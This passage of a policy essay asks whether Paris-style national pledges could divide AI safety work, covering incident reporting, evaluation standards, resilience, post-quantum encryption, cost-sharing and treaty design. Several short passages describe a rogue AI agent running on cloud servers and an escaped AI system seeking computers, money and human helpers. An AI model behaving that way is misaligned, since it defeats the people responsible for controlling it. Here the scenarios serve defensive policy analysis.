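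Incident reports come closer to a true sum. If a fault causes harm once in every million uses of an AI system, a country whose people use the system two million times a year would see about two cases, too few to reveal a pattern. Fifty such countries would together see about a hundred. It would not matter which fifty contributed, provided they recorded cases in the same way and did not count any case twice. The public AI Incident Database already accepts reports from anyone, and an OECD monitor gathers incidents from the news.

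Public reports can't cover harm that only a developer can see. California's law on frontier AI therefore requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The European Union's code of practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. California will publish only anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027, so other governments may learn of a fault long after the state does. The Paris Call's promised repository of evaluation findings could help share test results, but a repository for incidents would need rules on what to report and when.

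### Drafting and adopting standards

Standards turn what evaluators learn into instructions that others can follow. In December 2025, CAISI, which is part of the US standards agency NIST, met in San Diego with members of the international network and company representatives to discuss automated testing. By February 2026, it had followed up with draft practices for running benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, and was inviting public comments (NIST, 2026).

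The network built on this American guidance, NIST AI 800-2, in its first guide to best practice, which it completed around a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. The guide is for evaluators outside the AI companies and, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), covers how to choose benchmarks, compare results fairly, draw out a model's full ability and keep useful records. France, Canada and Singapore also published advice on related questions, such as what to test first when money and time are short.

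Having several contributors clearly helped in drafting the guide, but following it is voluntary, and AISI names no evaluator or developer that has adopted it. If only the institutes that wrote it follow it, their results will be easier to compare, but the companies that build the models need not change anything.

The European Union's code of practice has got further. Thirteen independent experts drafted it with input from more than 1,000 participants, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. By early August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon had signed the whole code, and xAI had signed the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, citing legal uncertainty, and neither Moonshot nor DeepSeek was listed as a signatory. Five of the eight developers at or near the frontier had therefore accepted the safety chapter.

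Another thousand comments on the draft or signatures from a hundred small companies would not have made up for Meta's refusal to sign. Meta must still show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act. Adding participants to the drafting also has diminishing returns, since the first few hundred probably raise most of the important points. A larger group can include more people who want a weaker text.

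### Protecting hospitals, grids and software

Societal resilience is the ability of institutions, networks and people to withstand and recover from harm done with or by AI. The Singapore Consensus gave it its own section in 2026 because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. Mengesha (2026) similarly argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that even 99% reliable prevention is unlikely to contain every failure. If a safeguard faces 100 independent threats and has a 99% chance of stopping each, the chance that at least one gets through is 63%.

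Protection adds up most simply when many people depend on the same software. If a volunteer in Brazil finds and repairs a flaw in a program that banks around the world use, every bank that installs the repair benefits. The benefit would be the same if a volunteer in Poland had done the work. Bengio and colleagues say in the Singapore Consensus that new AI models have increased the number of flaws found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. But each organisation still has to install the repairs, and attackers can use similar models to look for flaws that nobody has repaired.

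Preparing a hospital has more local benefits. If 100 of a country's 1,000 hospitals learn to work without their computers, those 100 can keep treating patients during a cyberattack. Preparing another 100 doubles that number, so the benefits add up within the country, though they do very little for patients abroad.

Networks may fail at their weakest point. In February 2024, criminals broke into Change Healthcare, a US company that processes medical payments, through a remote-access portal that did not require a second login check. The attack disrupted payments to hospitals and pharmacies nationwide, including those with excellent security. Power grids have a similar problem because one failure can overload the equipment around it.

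Screening orders for synthetic DNA has the same weakness. The Singapore Consensus recommends screening as a defence against AI-assisted biological attacks, but a buyer turned away by one supplier can go to another that does not screen.

Responses to an emergency also have to be compatible. Suppose a rogue AI agent is running on a cloud provider's computers. The provider plans to shut it down at once, while the police plan to keep it running and trace its owner. Each plan is sensible, but the provider and the police cannot both carry theirs out. Mengesha proposes a registry in which developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies file what they would do in specified scenarios. A public authority would then look for gaps and conflicts, and companies might forfeit a bond if they failed to act as promised.

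Mengesha argues that society invests too little in resilience because the benefits are spread widely while a few organisations bear the costs. The argument is more convincing for shared software and joint emergency plans than for backup generators. A hospital that buys a generator protects its own patients, so it has good reason to pay, whereas a company that maintains free software used by a million others gets only a tiny part of the benefit.

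### The move to post-quantum cryptography

The current move to post-quantum encryption shows what partly completed protection is worth. When two computers open a secure connection, they usually agree on a secret key using a mathematical problem that outsiders cannot solve. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could solve the problems behind many of today's methods. Post-quantum methods use different problems that experts expect to remain hard. The move began around 2016, according to The Information's *NSA Advises Immediate Switch to Post-Quantum Cryptography After AI Findings*.

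AI made the switch more urgent in late 2026. On 2 December, American security agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in current use. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but that the National Security Agency (NSA) urged those responsible for the government's most sensitive networks to speed up the switch.

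These still unpublished discoveries are separate from the results Anthropic published on 30 November about lattices, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found that Anthropic's attack does not break the American standards and advised organisations to continue the move.

Many people have to act before a network is safe. Mathematicians design encryption methods and try to break them, and standards agencies choose among them. NIST considered 82 candidates from 25 countries before publishing its first three post-quantum standards in August 2024. Software and equipment makers then have to build the methods into their products, and the organisations that use those products have to find every place where they rely on old encryption. The NSA told owners, operators and vendors of national security systems to make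 such inventories and prepare upgrades, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Urge Post-Quantum Shift as AI Advances Affect Cryptography* (2026).

A web connection gets the new protection only if both ends support it. Let p be the share of browsers that do and q the share of websites. If browsers and websites meet at random,

share of connections protected = p × q.

When half of browsers and half of websites have upgraded, a quarter of connections use post-quantum encryption. If every browser then upgrades, the figure rises to half, and each further website that upgrades protects twice as many connections as it would have before. If no browser upgrades, upgrading websites protects no connections. A few companies make nearly all browsers, so their decisions matter far more than those of most governments. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, reported in October 2025 that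 more than half of the human traffic it handled already used post-quantum encryption.

Upgrading the encryption on only some connections is still valuable, because each upgraded connection is safer. But an upgrade cannot protect messages that somebody has already copied. Sabin (2026), in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*, reports the NSA's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later.

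Suppose a hospital must keep its records secret for 20 years, but attackers will be able to break its current encryption in ten. If the hospital upgrades after four years, attackers who have recorded its traffic will eventually be able to read four years of records that should still be secret. Upgrading after two years would reduce that to two years of records. Each year of delay adds to the exposed records much as each year of emissions adds to the CO2 in the air, except that nobody can take back the recorded traffic.

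Some protection still depends on the weakest part. If a record passes through five organisations, each with an independent 90% chance of having upgraded, the chance that it is protected all the way is only 59%. Encryption methods also help computers check that a software update is genuine. As long as a computer accepts an old method, someone who can break that method may be able to forge an update, even if the computer also supports a newer method. The NSA therefore has good reason to instruct organisations to find and remove unapproved methods as well as add better ones.

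### Spending and the gap between rich and poor

Nobody has a reliable total for spending on resilience to AI. Governments rarely separate it from ordinary spending on cybersecurity, health or civil defence. In 2024, the White House estimated that moving federal systems to post-quantum cryptography would cost about $7.1 billion between 2025 and 2035, not counting national security systems. That estimate covers one measure in one government, and quantum computers had already prompted the move before the AI discoveries.

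Private funding figures are also hard to interpret. Microsoft and OpenAI announced a $2 million fund for societal resilience in 2024. In October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation committed $25 billion to health and AI resilience combined, without saying how it would divide the money. Researchers are still working out how to judge such efforts. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) extends an earlier framework for measuring a society's capacity to cope so that it covers AI agents.

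The gap between rich and poor countries is easier to see than the total contribution. In a World Economic Forum survey published in 2025, 15% of respondents in Europe and North America lacked confidence in their country's ability to respond to a major cyberattack on critical infrastructure, compared with 36% in Africa and 42% in Latin America. The survey measures confidence, not performance, but there is a similar gap in resources for evaluation. Adan and colleagues cite a United Nations estimate that only 5% of Africa's AI specialists have enough computing power.

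A rich country can make up for a poor one's shortfall only where the result is shared, as with repairs to common software or a published test. Closing the rest of the shortfall requires money, equipment and trained people in the poor country.

### When resilience is not enough

A large enough disaster may overwhelm even a well-prepared country. Suppose its hospitals can take 1,000 extra patients in an emergency. If an AI-assisted attack injures 500 people, the hospitals can treat them all. If it injures 100,000, they can treat 1%, and doubling the extra capacity would raise this to 2%. The additional places would still save lives, so each contribution to capacity would still add to the country's protection, but the country could not afford enough places to treat everyone.

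A global disaster would also remove the help that countries count on from each other. After an earthquake, neighbouring countries can send doctors and generators, but if an attack disables hospitals, power and communications everywhere, there may be no unaffected country to send them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". Resilience in the sense of recovery offers little if control cannot be regained.

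Resilience may help earlier, though, while an escaped AI system is still weak. Such a system would need computers to run on, and perhaps money and people willing to help it, so secure servers and alert banks could slow it down. Nobody knows how long the delay would last, and it might be very short if the system were much more capable than its pursuers. Countries therefore have good reason to invest in resilience against the many failures they can survive, but it cannot replace care by frontier developers.

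The table applies the two-part test to each kind of work. "Partly summed" means that effort adds up only within limits, such as inside one country or until new evaluations duplicate existing ones.

| Work | Does anyone's effort raise the total? | Can it replace someone else's? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing public models in new languages and settings | Yes | Yes, with the same language or expertise | Summed |
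| Repeating the same tests | Only at first | Yes, but shared errors remain | Partly summed |
| Inventing new evaluation methods | Only if it produces a better method | Rarely | Not summed |
| Testing unreleased models | Only with the developer's permission | No | Not summed |
| Reporting incidents | Yes, if definitions match | Yes for public incidents, no for those inside a company | Partly summed |
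| Drafting standards | Yes, with diminishing returns | Mostly | Partly summed |
| Adopting developer standards | Only if the adopter is a relevant developer | No | Not summed |
| Finding and repairing flaws in shared software | Yes | Yes | Summed |
| Preparing separate hospitals and other services | Yes, mostly locally | Rarely across borders | Partly summed |
| Protecting tightly linked networks | Only if it strengthens the weakest part | No | Not summed |
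| Moving to post-quantum encryption | Yes, once the other end has upgraded | No | Partly summed |
| Containing a single overwhelming event | Too little to matter | No | Not summed |

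## Where Paris-style pledges could apply to AI safety

National pledges look most promising for work in which each country's contribution adds to the total, such as testing public models and repairing shared software. But the people who call for an AI version of the Paris Agreement do not propose dividing such work into national shares, and want to copy other parts of the climate regime instead.

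### What the proposals would copy

Ana Palacio, a former Spanish foreign minister, made the most direct appeal in *AI needs its own Paris Agreement* (August 2026). Palacio praises the climate treaty for combining voluntary commitments with mutual pressure, regular updates, reliable measurement and broad participation. Palacio would add the testing, limits and verification that nuclear treaties use where governments do not trust one another. The agreement would define frontier models, protect model weights, and require incident reports and independent tests of dangerous systems. Political bodies could impose consequences on anyone who ignored their commitments.

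Most of Palacio's proposals are common rules for every frontier developer. Only the broad membership and the practice of revising commitments come from the Paris Agreement, and they may be hard to combine with the rest. Nearly every country joined that treaty partly because it left out penalties, which Palacio would add.

The Harvard International Review calls for a broad, legally binding treaty. The Council of Europe opened a binding AI convention for signature in 2024, but critics object to its exceptions for private and military activities. The Review acknowledges that the biggest contributors to AI risk might stay out of a wider treaty, and that most experts who compare climate and AI governance would rather copy the IPCC. Its case is partly symbolic, since an agreement between rivals would show that diplomacy is still possible. That might make later negotiations easier, but it would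 not make any developer more careful.

Drawing on the history of climate talks, Perlo wants AI summits to start work on binding agreements immediately, so that governments have a text ready if severe risks become concrete. Governments held their first climate conference in Berlin in 1995, years before scientists reached a very strong consensus that people were causing the warming, and adopted the Kyoto Protocol two years later. They did not reach the Paris Agreement, which Perlo considers meagre, until the 21st conference.

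The Paris Call, as published by the Government of the Netherlands, also sets no amount of money, staff or testing for any country, so a government that wanted to pledge a share would have to set its own.

### A specimen national pledge

Suppose a rich country with no frontier developer wrote an AI safety plan in the style of a nationally determined contribution. Within two years, it might promise to:

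- employ 60 people to test AI models, up from 20
- spend $30 million a year on evaluation and publish all results that are not sensitive
- test the ten most widely used models every six months in its four main languages
- bring 400 of its 500 most critical systems, such as hospitals, power stations and payment networks, up to a stated security standard
- give poorer countries $10 million a year for evaluators, computing time and security upgrades.

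Auditors could check every line, which is not true of most AI pledges so far. The table compares each line with the four features that make climate shares workable.

| Line | Common unit? | Can others make up a shortfall? | Is half worth having? | Is there time to correct a failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing staff | People, but skills differ | Yes, with the same skills | Yes | Usually, for public models |
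| Evaluation funding | Money | Yes, if results are published | Yes | Usually, for public models |
| Languages covered | Languages, but sizes differ | Only with people who speak them | Yes | Until the gap causes harm |
| Critical systems secured | Systems, but importance differs | Rarely | Yes, unless they are linked | Only until an attack |
| Support for poorer countries | Money | Yes | Yes | Usually |

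Money is the closest equivalent to the tonne of carbon dioxide as a unit for pledges, but a dollar does not buy the same amount of work everywhere. If a tester costs $150,000 a year in a rich country and $30,000 in a poor one, $3 million pays for a year's work by 20 testers in the rich country or 100 in the poor one. Counting languages has a similar flaw, because a language with 200 million speakers counts the same as one with 200,000. Weighting by speakers would correct this but would give governments a reason to ignore small languages.

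A pledge to secure critical systems fits the Paris model worst. A government would probably start with the easiest systems, and the last hundred might include the national payment network. Another country could not make up for that gap by securing a hundred more of its own systems.

Governments could find more items for their pledges in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. The report uses public information and 22 indicators to assess how well 24 countries have prepared for frontier AI risks. Fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses, so a pledge to set up a reporting system would fill a gap. But the indicators mainly record which laws, institutions and procedures a country has, and a country can have an incident database that nobody uses.

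### Counting effort instead of safety

A country could keep all five promises in the specimen pledge without making anyone safer, because they cover only staff, money and tests. The pledge counts these inputs because nobody can measure the safety they produce. Climate plans mostly avoid this problem because they count emissions, which a government still has to report even if it wastes its climate budget.

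Testing improves safety only if it finds flaws and somebody repairs them:

flaws removed = tests × flaws found per test × share repaired.

Suppose country A runs 1,000 tests and finds one flaw per 50 tests, but developers repair only 10% of the flaws it reports. That removes two flaws. Country B runs 200 better tests and finds one flaw per 20 tests, and developers repair 80% of them, which removes eight. If pledges were measured in tests, country A would look five times as generous while removing a quarter as many flaws.

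Test results can also be hard to interpret. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, point out that small changes to a prompt can alter a model's score, and that nobody can anticipate every dangerous ability. They cite AISI's own view that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. They also discuss Luca Righetti's argument that a model that does badly on a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that does well is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model may answer biology questions without being able to help a novice make a weapon.

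Righetti suggests starting from the evidence that would persuade policymakers to act, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon with an AI model's help. One such trial could be worth more than hundreds of quizzes, but under a pledge based on the number of tests, it would earn the same credit as a single quiz.

In some lines of its pledge, a government could promise results instead. For example, it could hire outsiders to attack its critical systems every year and publish the proportion that withstood the attacks. This would work for hospitals and payment networks, where a simulated attack resembles a real one, but not for the chance that a frontier developer loses control of a future model.

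### Three ways to divide the cost

Suppose three states set up a shared fund of $1 billion a year for testing and resilience. The first is a frontier state with a national income of $15 trillion, 5,000 trained evaluators and 300 million AI users. The second is a rich state without frontier developers, with an income of $4.5 trillion, 4,800 evaluators and 100 million users. The third is a poor state with an income of $0.5 trillion, 200 evaluators and 100 million users.

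| Rule | Frontier state | Rich state | Poor state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth, by national income | 75% | 22.5% | 2.5% |
| Capacity, by trained evaluators | 50% | 48% | 2% |
| Responsibility, by frontier developers | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Responsibility, by number of users | 60% | 20% | 20% |

Every government can find a reasonable principle that favors it. The frontier state does best if contributions are based on capacity, and the rich state pays nothing if responsibility means having frontier developers. If contributions were based on the number of users, the poor state would pay $200 million, or 0.04% of its income, while the frontier state would pay 0.004%. Counting users still seems fair in one respect, since people who use AI create some of the risk of fraud and misuse.

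History matters less in AI safety than in climate policy. Carbon dioxide emitted in 1950 is still warming the planet, whereas a model its developer has switched off adds nothing to today's hazard. The main exception is a model with published weights, because copies remain in use.

The three states could divide the cost by wealth but assign the work by ability. If a tenth of the testing needs people who speak the poor state's languages, its evaluators could do $100 million of the work while its government paid $25 million. The other two states would then pay it a net $75 million, much as a rich country can pay for emission cuts in a poor one.

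Care in frontier development should stay outside the fund. Otherwise the frontier state might treat its $750 million as payment for leaving its developers alone, which is the diluted accountability that Blomquist and colleagues feared. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that drew on 272 experts, also concludes that primary responsibility should remain with AI developers and those who govern them, while other actors add layers of defence without replacing them. The study warns that competition could weaken both developers' care and government oversight at once, because it tempts developers to cut precautions and lobby for looser rules.

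### Spending a third on safety

The best-known numerical proposal applies to budgets instead of countries. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023; published in *Science* in May 2024) calls on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. It cites estimates that only 1–3% of AI publications were about safety.

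This rule divides the burden roughly by responsibility. A company that spends $30 billion a year on AI research would owe $10 billion, and a country that funds none would owe nothing. The obligation also grows with the developer's research spending, whereas OpenAI's 20% pledge covered only the computing power it had secured by 2023.

However, a developer could meet the one-third rule in ways with very different effects. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, describes a hypothetical developer that devotes 50% of its computing power to making models more capable, 5% to safety research and 45% to serving customers. If computing power stands in for the budget, safety gets one eleventh of the research total. The developer could raise this to a third by moving about 13 percentage points from capability research to safety. In Gan's model, the speed of research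 depends on the square root of its computing power, so capabilities would advance about 14% more slowly at any given stage.

The same developer could instead take 20 percentage points from its customers' share. Safety would rise to 25% and capability research would stay at 50%. Safety would again make up a third of all research, but the developer would not slow down.

More safety research could still help. Gan calculates that if customers gave up services worth 11.5% of what they would otherwise receive during the takeoff, and the developer did more of the extra safety research early, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 51%. A starting probability of 25% would fall to 14%. These results depend on how productive Gan assumes safety research to be, which nobody has measured.

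The rule would be harder to check than to set. Gan notes that outsiders can detect and count computing power more easily than they can tell safety research from capability research, and that legitimate safety work can make a model more capable. For instance, training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell. A developer could therefore reach the one-third share partly by relabeling existing work as safety research.

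### Differentiated duties

Chinese institutions and many developing countries want AI governance to copy the climate principle of common but differentiated responsibilities. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) proposes assigning duties according to each country's development, technical capacity and governance. Developers with the most advanced technology would assess and manage the risks of frontier models, and those affected by the models would have a right to supervise.

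Part of the argument is that developing countries may have to follow standards they had no hand in writing. The report cites a United Nations count of participation in seven major AI governance initiatives: only seven of the 193 member states had taken part in all of them, and 118 had taken part in none. Relative to average incomes, AI chips also cost African countries 10 to 30 times as much as they cost developed ones. The report suggests development funds, special bonds and debt relief for countries that meet agreed targets.

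*Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares two resolutions adopted by the UN General Assembly that reflect different priorities. The one promoted by China calls on states to include AI capacity-building in their national policies and to cooperate more. The one promoted by the United States focuses on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, and also invites companies and other groups to contribute within their own roles.

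It is reasonable to ask poor countries for less money and fewer testing staff, but asking less of their frontier developers would be dangerous. China is the difficult case because it has long described itself as a developing country. Its exemption under the Kyoto Protocol helped turn American politicians against that treaty, and Perlo reports that the US House of Representatives voted unanimously in 2023 for a bill called the "PRC Is Not a Developing Country Act". An AI agreement that excused Moonshot or DeepSeek because of China's average income would probably meet the same opposition, and it would leave the hazards they pose unaddressed.

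The World Internet Conference's 2026 report offers a better basis by assigning responsibility according to an actor's actual control over models, access to information and ability to respond. Under that rule, Moonshot and OpenAI would have the same duties when they train equally dangerous models, and Kenya would have none of those duties until someone trained such a model there.

### Common rules and the Montreal Protocol

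If countries choose their own pledges, there is no common minimum, so developers could move to the country with the loosest limits. Scholefield and colleagues therefore recommend a treaty with a single threshold of computing power. Developers above the threshold would face audits of their models, security and management. A network of AI safety institutes could pause their work if the risk was unacceptable.

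Governments would find it difficult to agree on a threshold. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed put the lowest threshold anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ calculations, a ten-thousandfold range. Governments would also have to revise the threshold as training methods improve, because developers could build an equally capable model with less computing power. One proposal calls for reviews at least once a year, and another calls for them every couple of months.

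Verification is harder still. In March, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argued in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* that China could not accept inspections that gave outsiders access to confidential weights and training methods. They also saw no reason for the United States to restrain its companies through an international agreement when it could regulate them at home. American companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors, but not to let China check the results.

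The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out CFCs and similar chemicals, shows how an agreement can discourage countries from staying out. Its parties banned imports of CFCs from countries that had not joined, and later banned exports to them and imports of products such as refrigerators that contained CFCs. A country outside the treaty could escape the bans if the parties found that it was following the rules. Poorer countries had ten extra years to comply and received money from a dedicated fund.

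Suppose staying out saves a country $10 billion a year, but each member that restricts trade costs it $2 billion. If three members do so, the country loses $6 billion in trade and still gains by staying out, but if six do, it loses $12 billion and does better to join. Trade measures can therefore turn a free-rider problem into an assurance problem.

An AI agreement could deny chips, cloud computing or customers to developers that rejected its rules. But such restrictions were easier to apply to CFCs. Customs officers could check a refrigerator for CFCs, whereas nobody can tell from a chatbot's answers how carefully its developer trained it. Chemical companies could make substitutes at a moderate cost, while a frontier developer has no substitute for a more capable model. Wilkinson and colleagues add that many developing countries prioritize access to AI, so they may be reluctant to cut off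 the companies that supply it. And if a government expects AI to give it a decisive military lead, losing a few markets may not persuade it to accept the rules.

### Conditional commitments and exit

The Montreal Protocol also reduced the risk of acting alone. It came into force only after at least 11 governments, representing two thirds of the world's consumption of the controlled chemicals, had ratified it. Basing the same rule on shares of computing power would be a mistake, because more than two thirds of recent AI computing power has gone to the United States. The United States and any ten other governments could then bring the treaty into force without China. Governments could reach even an 85% threshold without China. An AI agreement would do better to require ratification by every state with a frontier developer, although this would give each state a veto.

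Other commitments depend on what a model can do. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues want companies to make "if-then" commitments, which name the safety measures a developer will take if it finds a specified dangerous capability. Such a promise requires little action while the danger seems remote, so sceptical developers may sign it. It works only if the developer looks for the capability and reports what it finds.

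The parties to an agreement that limits AI development also need to decide when the limits will end. In the July workshop paper *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) surveyed arms control and environmental treaties and found none that specified criteria for ending the whole treaty. Finke recommends a five-year term for a hypothetical agreement between China and NATO members to cap the computing power used to train a model. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. These conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic changes to society. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

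A party could also leave early because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke chose this period because the fastest-built frontier data centre took about four months. If a country outside the agreement began to catch up, the parties would have time to respond. The Paris Agreement let nobody leave for its first three years and requires a year's notice.

A short notice period makes the agreement easier to join but also easier to leave. Finke assumes that breaking the agreement would mainly hurt a member's reputation. The World Internet Conference likewise hopes to curb withdrawals by publishing assessments of how well countries take part. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, however, grading players raised their pledges more than their contributions.

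A state might be more strongly deterred from leaving if everyone else would resume training larger models on the same day. But this threat makes the agreement fragile, because a single departure could end it. When the United States left the Paris Agreement, by contrast, every other country's emission cuts still counted. Some researchers have therefore proposed that the parties hold keys to one another's AI hardware, so that any of them could stop the others' training by withholding its key. That would greatly increase the penalty for leaving, but nobody has built such a system, and governments would have to trust it with some of their most valuable infrastructure.

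### Voluntary pledges as preparation

Defenders of voluntary pledges can reply that stricter rules need institutions, which take time to build. In the Vienna Convention of 1985, governments promised research on the ozone layer without agreeing to cut any particular chemical. Two years later, they agreed to specific cuts in the Montreal Protocol. Finke takes this as a precedent for working out details later. But because AI advances much faster than the ozone layer thinned, Finke would impose the limits on AI first and settle the conditions for relaxing them afterwards.

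Wilkinson and colleagues expect binding AI rules only after a crisis, just as new nuclear safety agreements followed the Chernobyl disaster. They find that governments respond best when institutions, experts and monitoring are already in place, so they recommend drafting treaties in advance and giving safety institutes the authority to act in an emergency. A country that had kept the specimen pledge would already have trained testers and published test results when negotiations began. But this preparation would be of little use if nobody could recover from the crisis.

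Voluntary pledges can also delay the rules they are meant to prepare for, if companies cite the pledges as proof that laws are unnecessary. Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues found in their experiment that an easy start does not reliably build trust either. Governments could guard against delay by setting a date on which a voluntary commitment becomes compulsory unless they vote to postpone it.

The choice of what to pledge also affects how easily a legislature could turn the pledge into law. If every frontier developer already reported incidents on the same form, a legislature could make the practice binding by adding a deadline and a fine. A promise to employ 60 testers would be a much weaker basis for a law.
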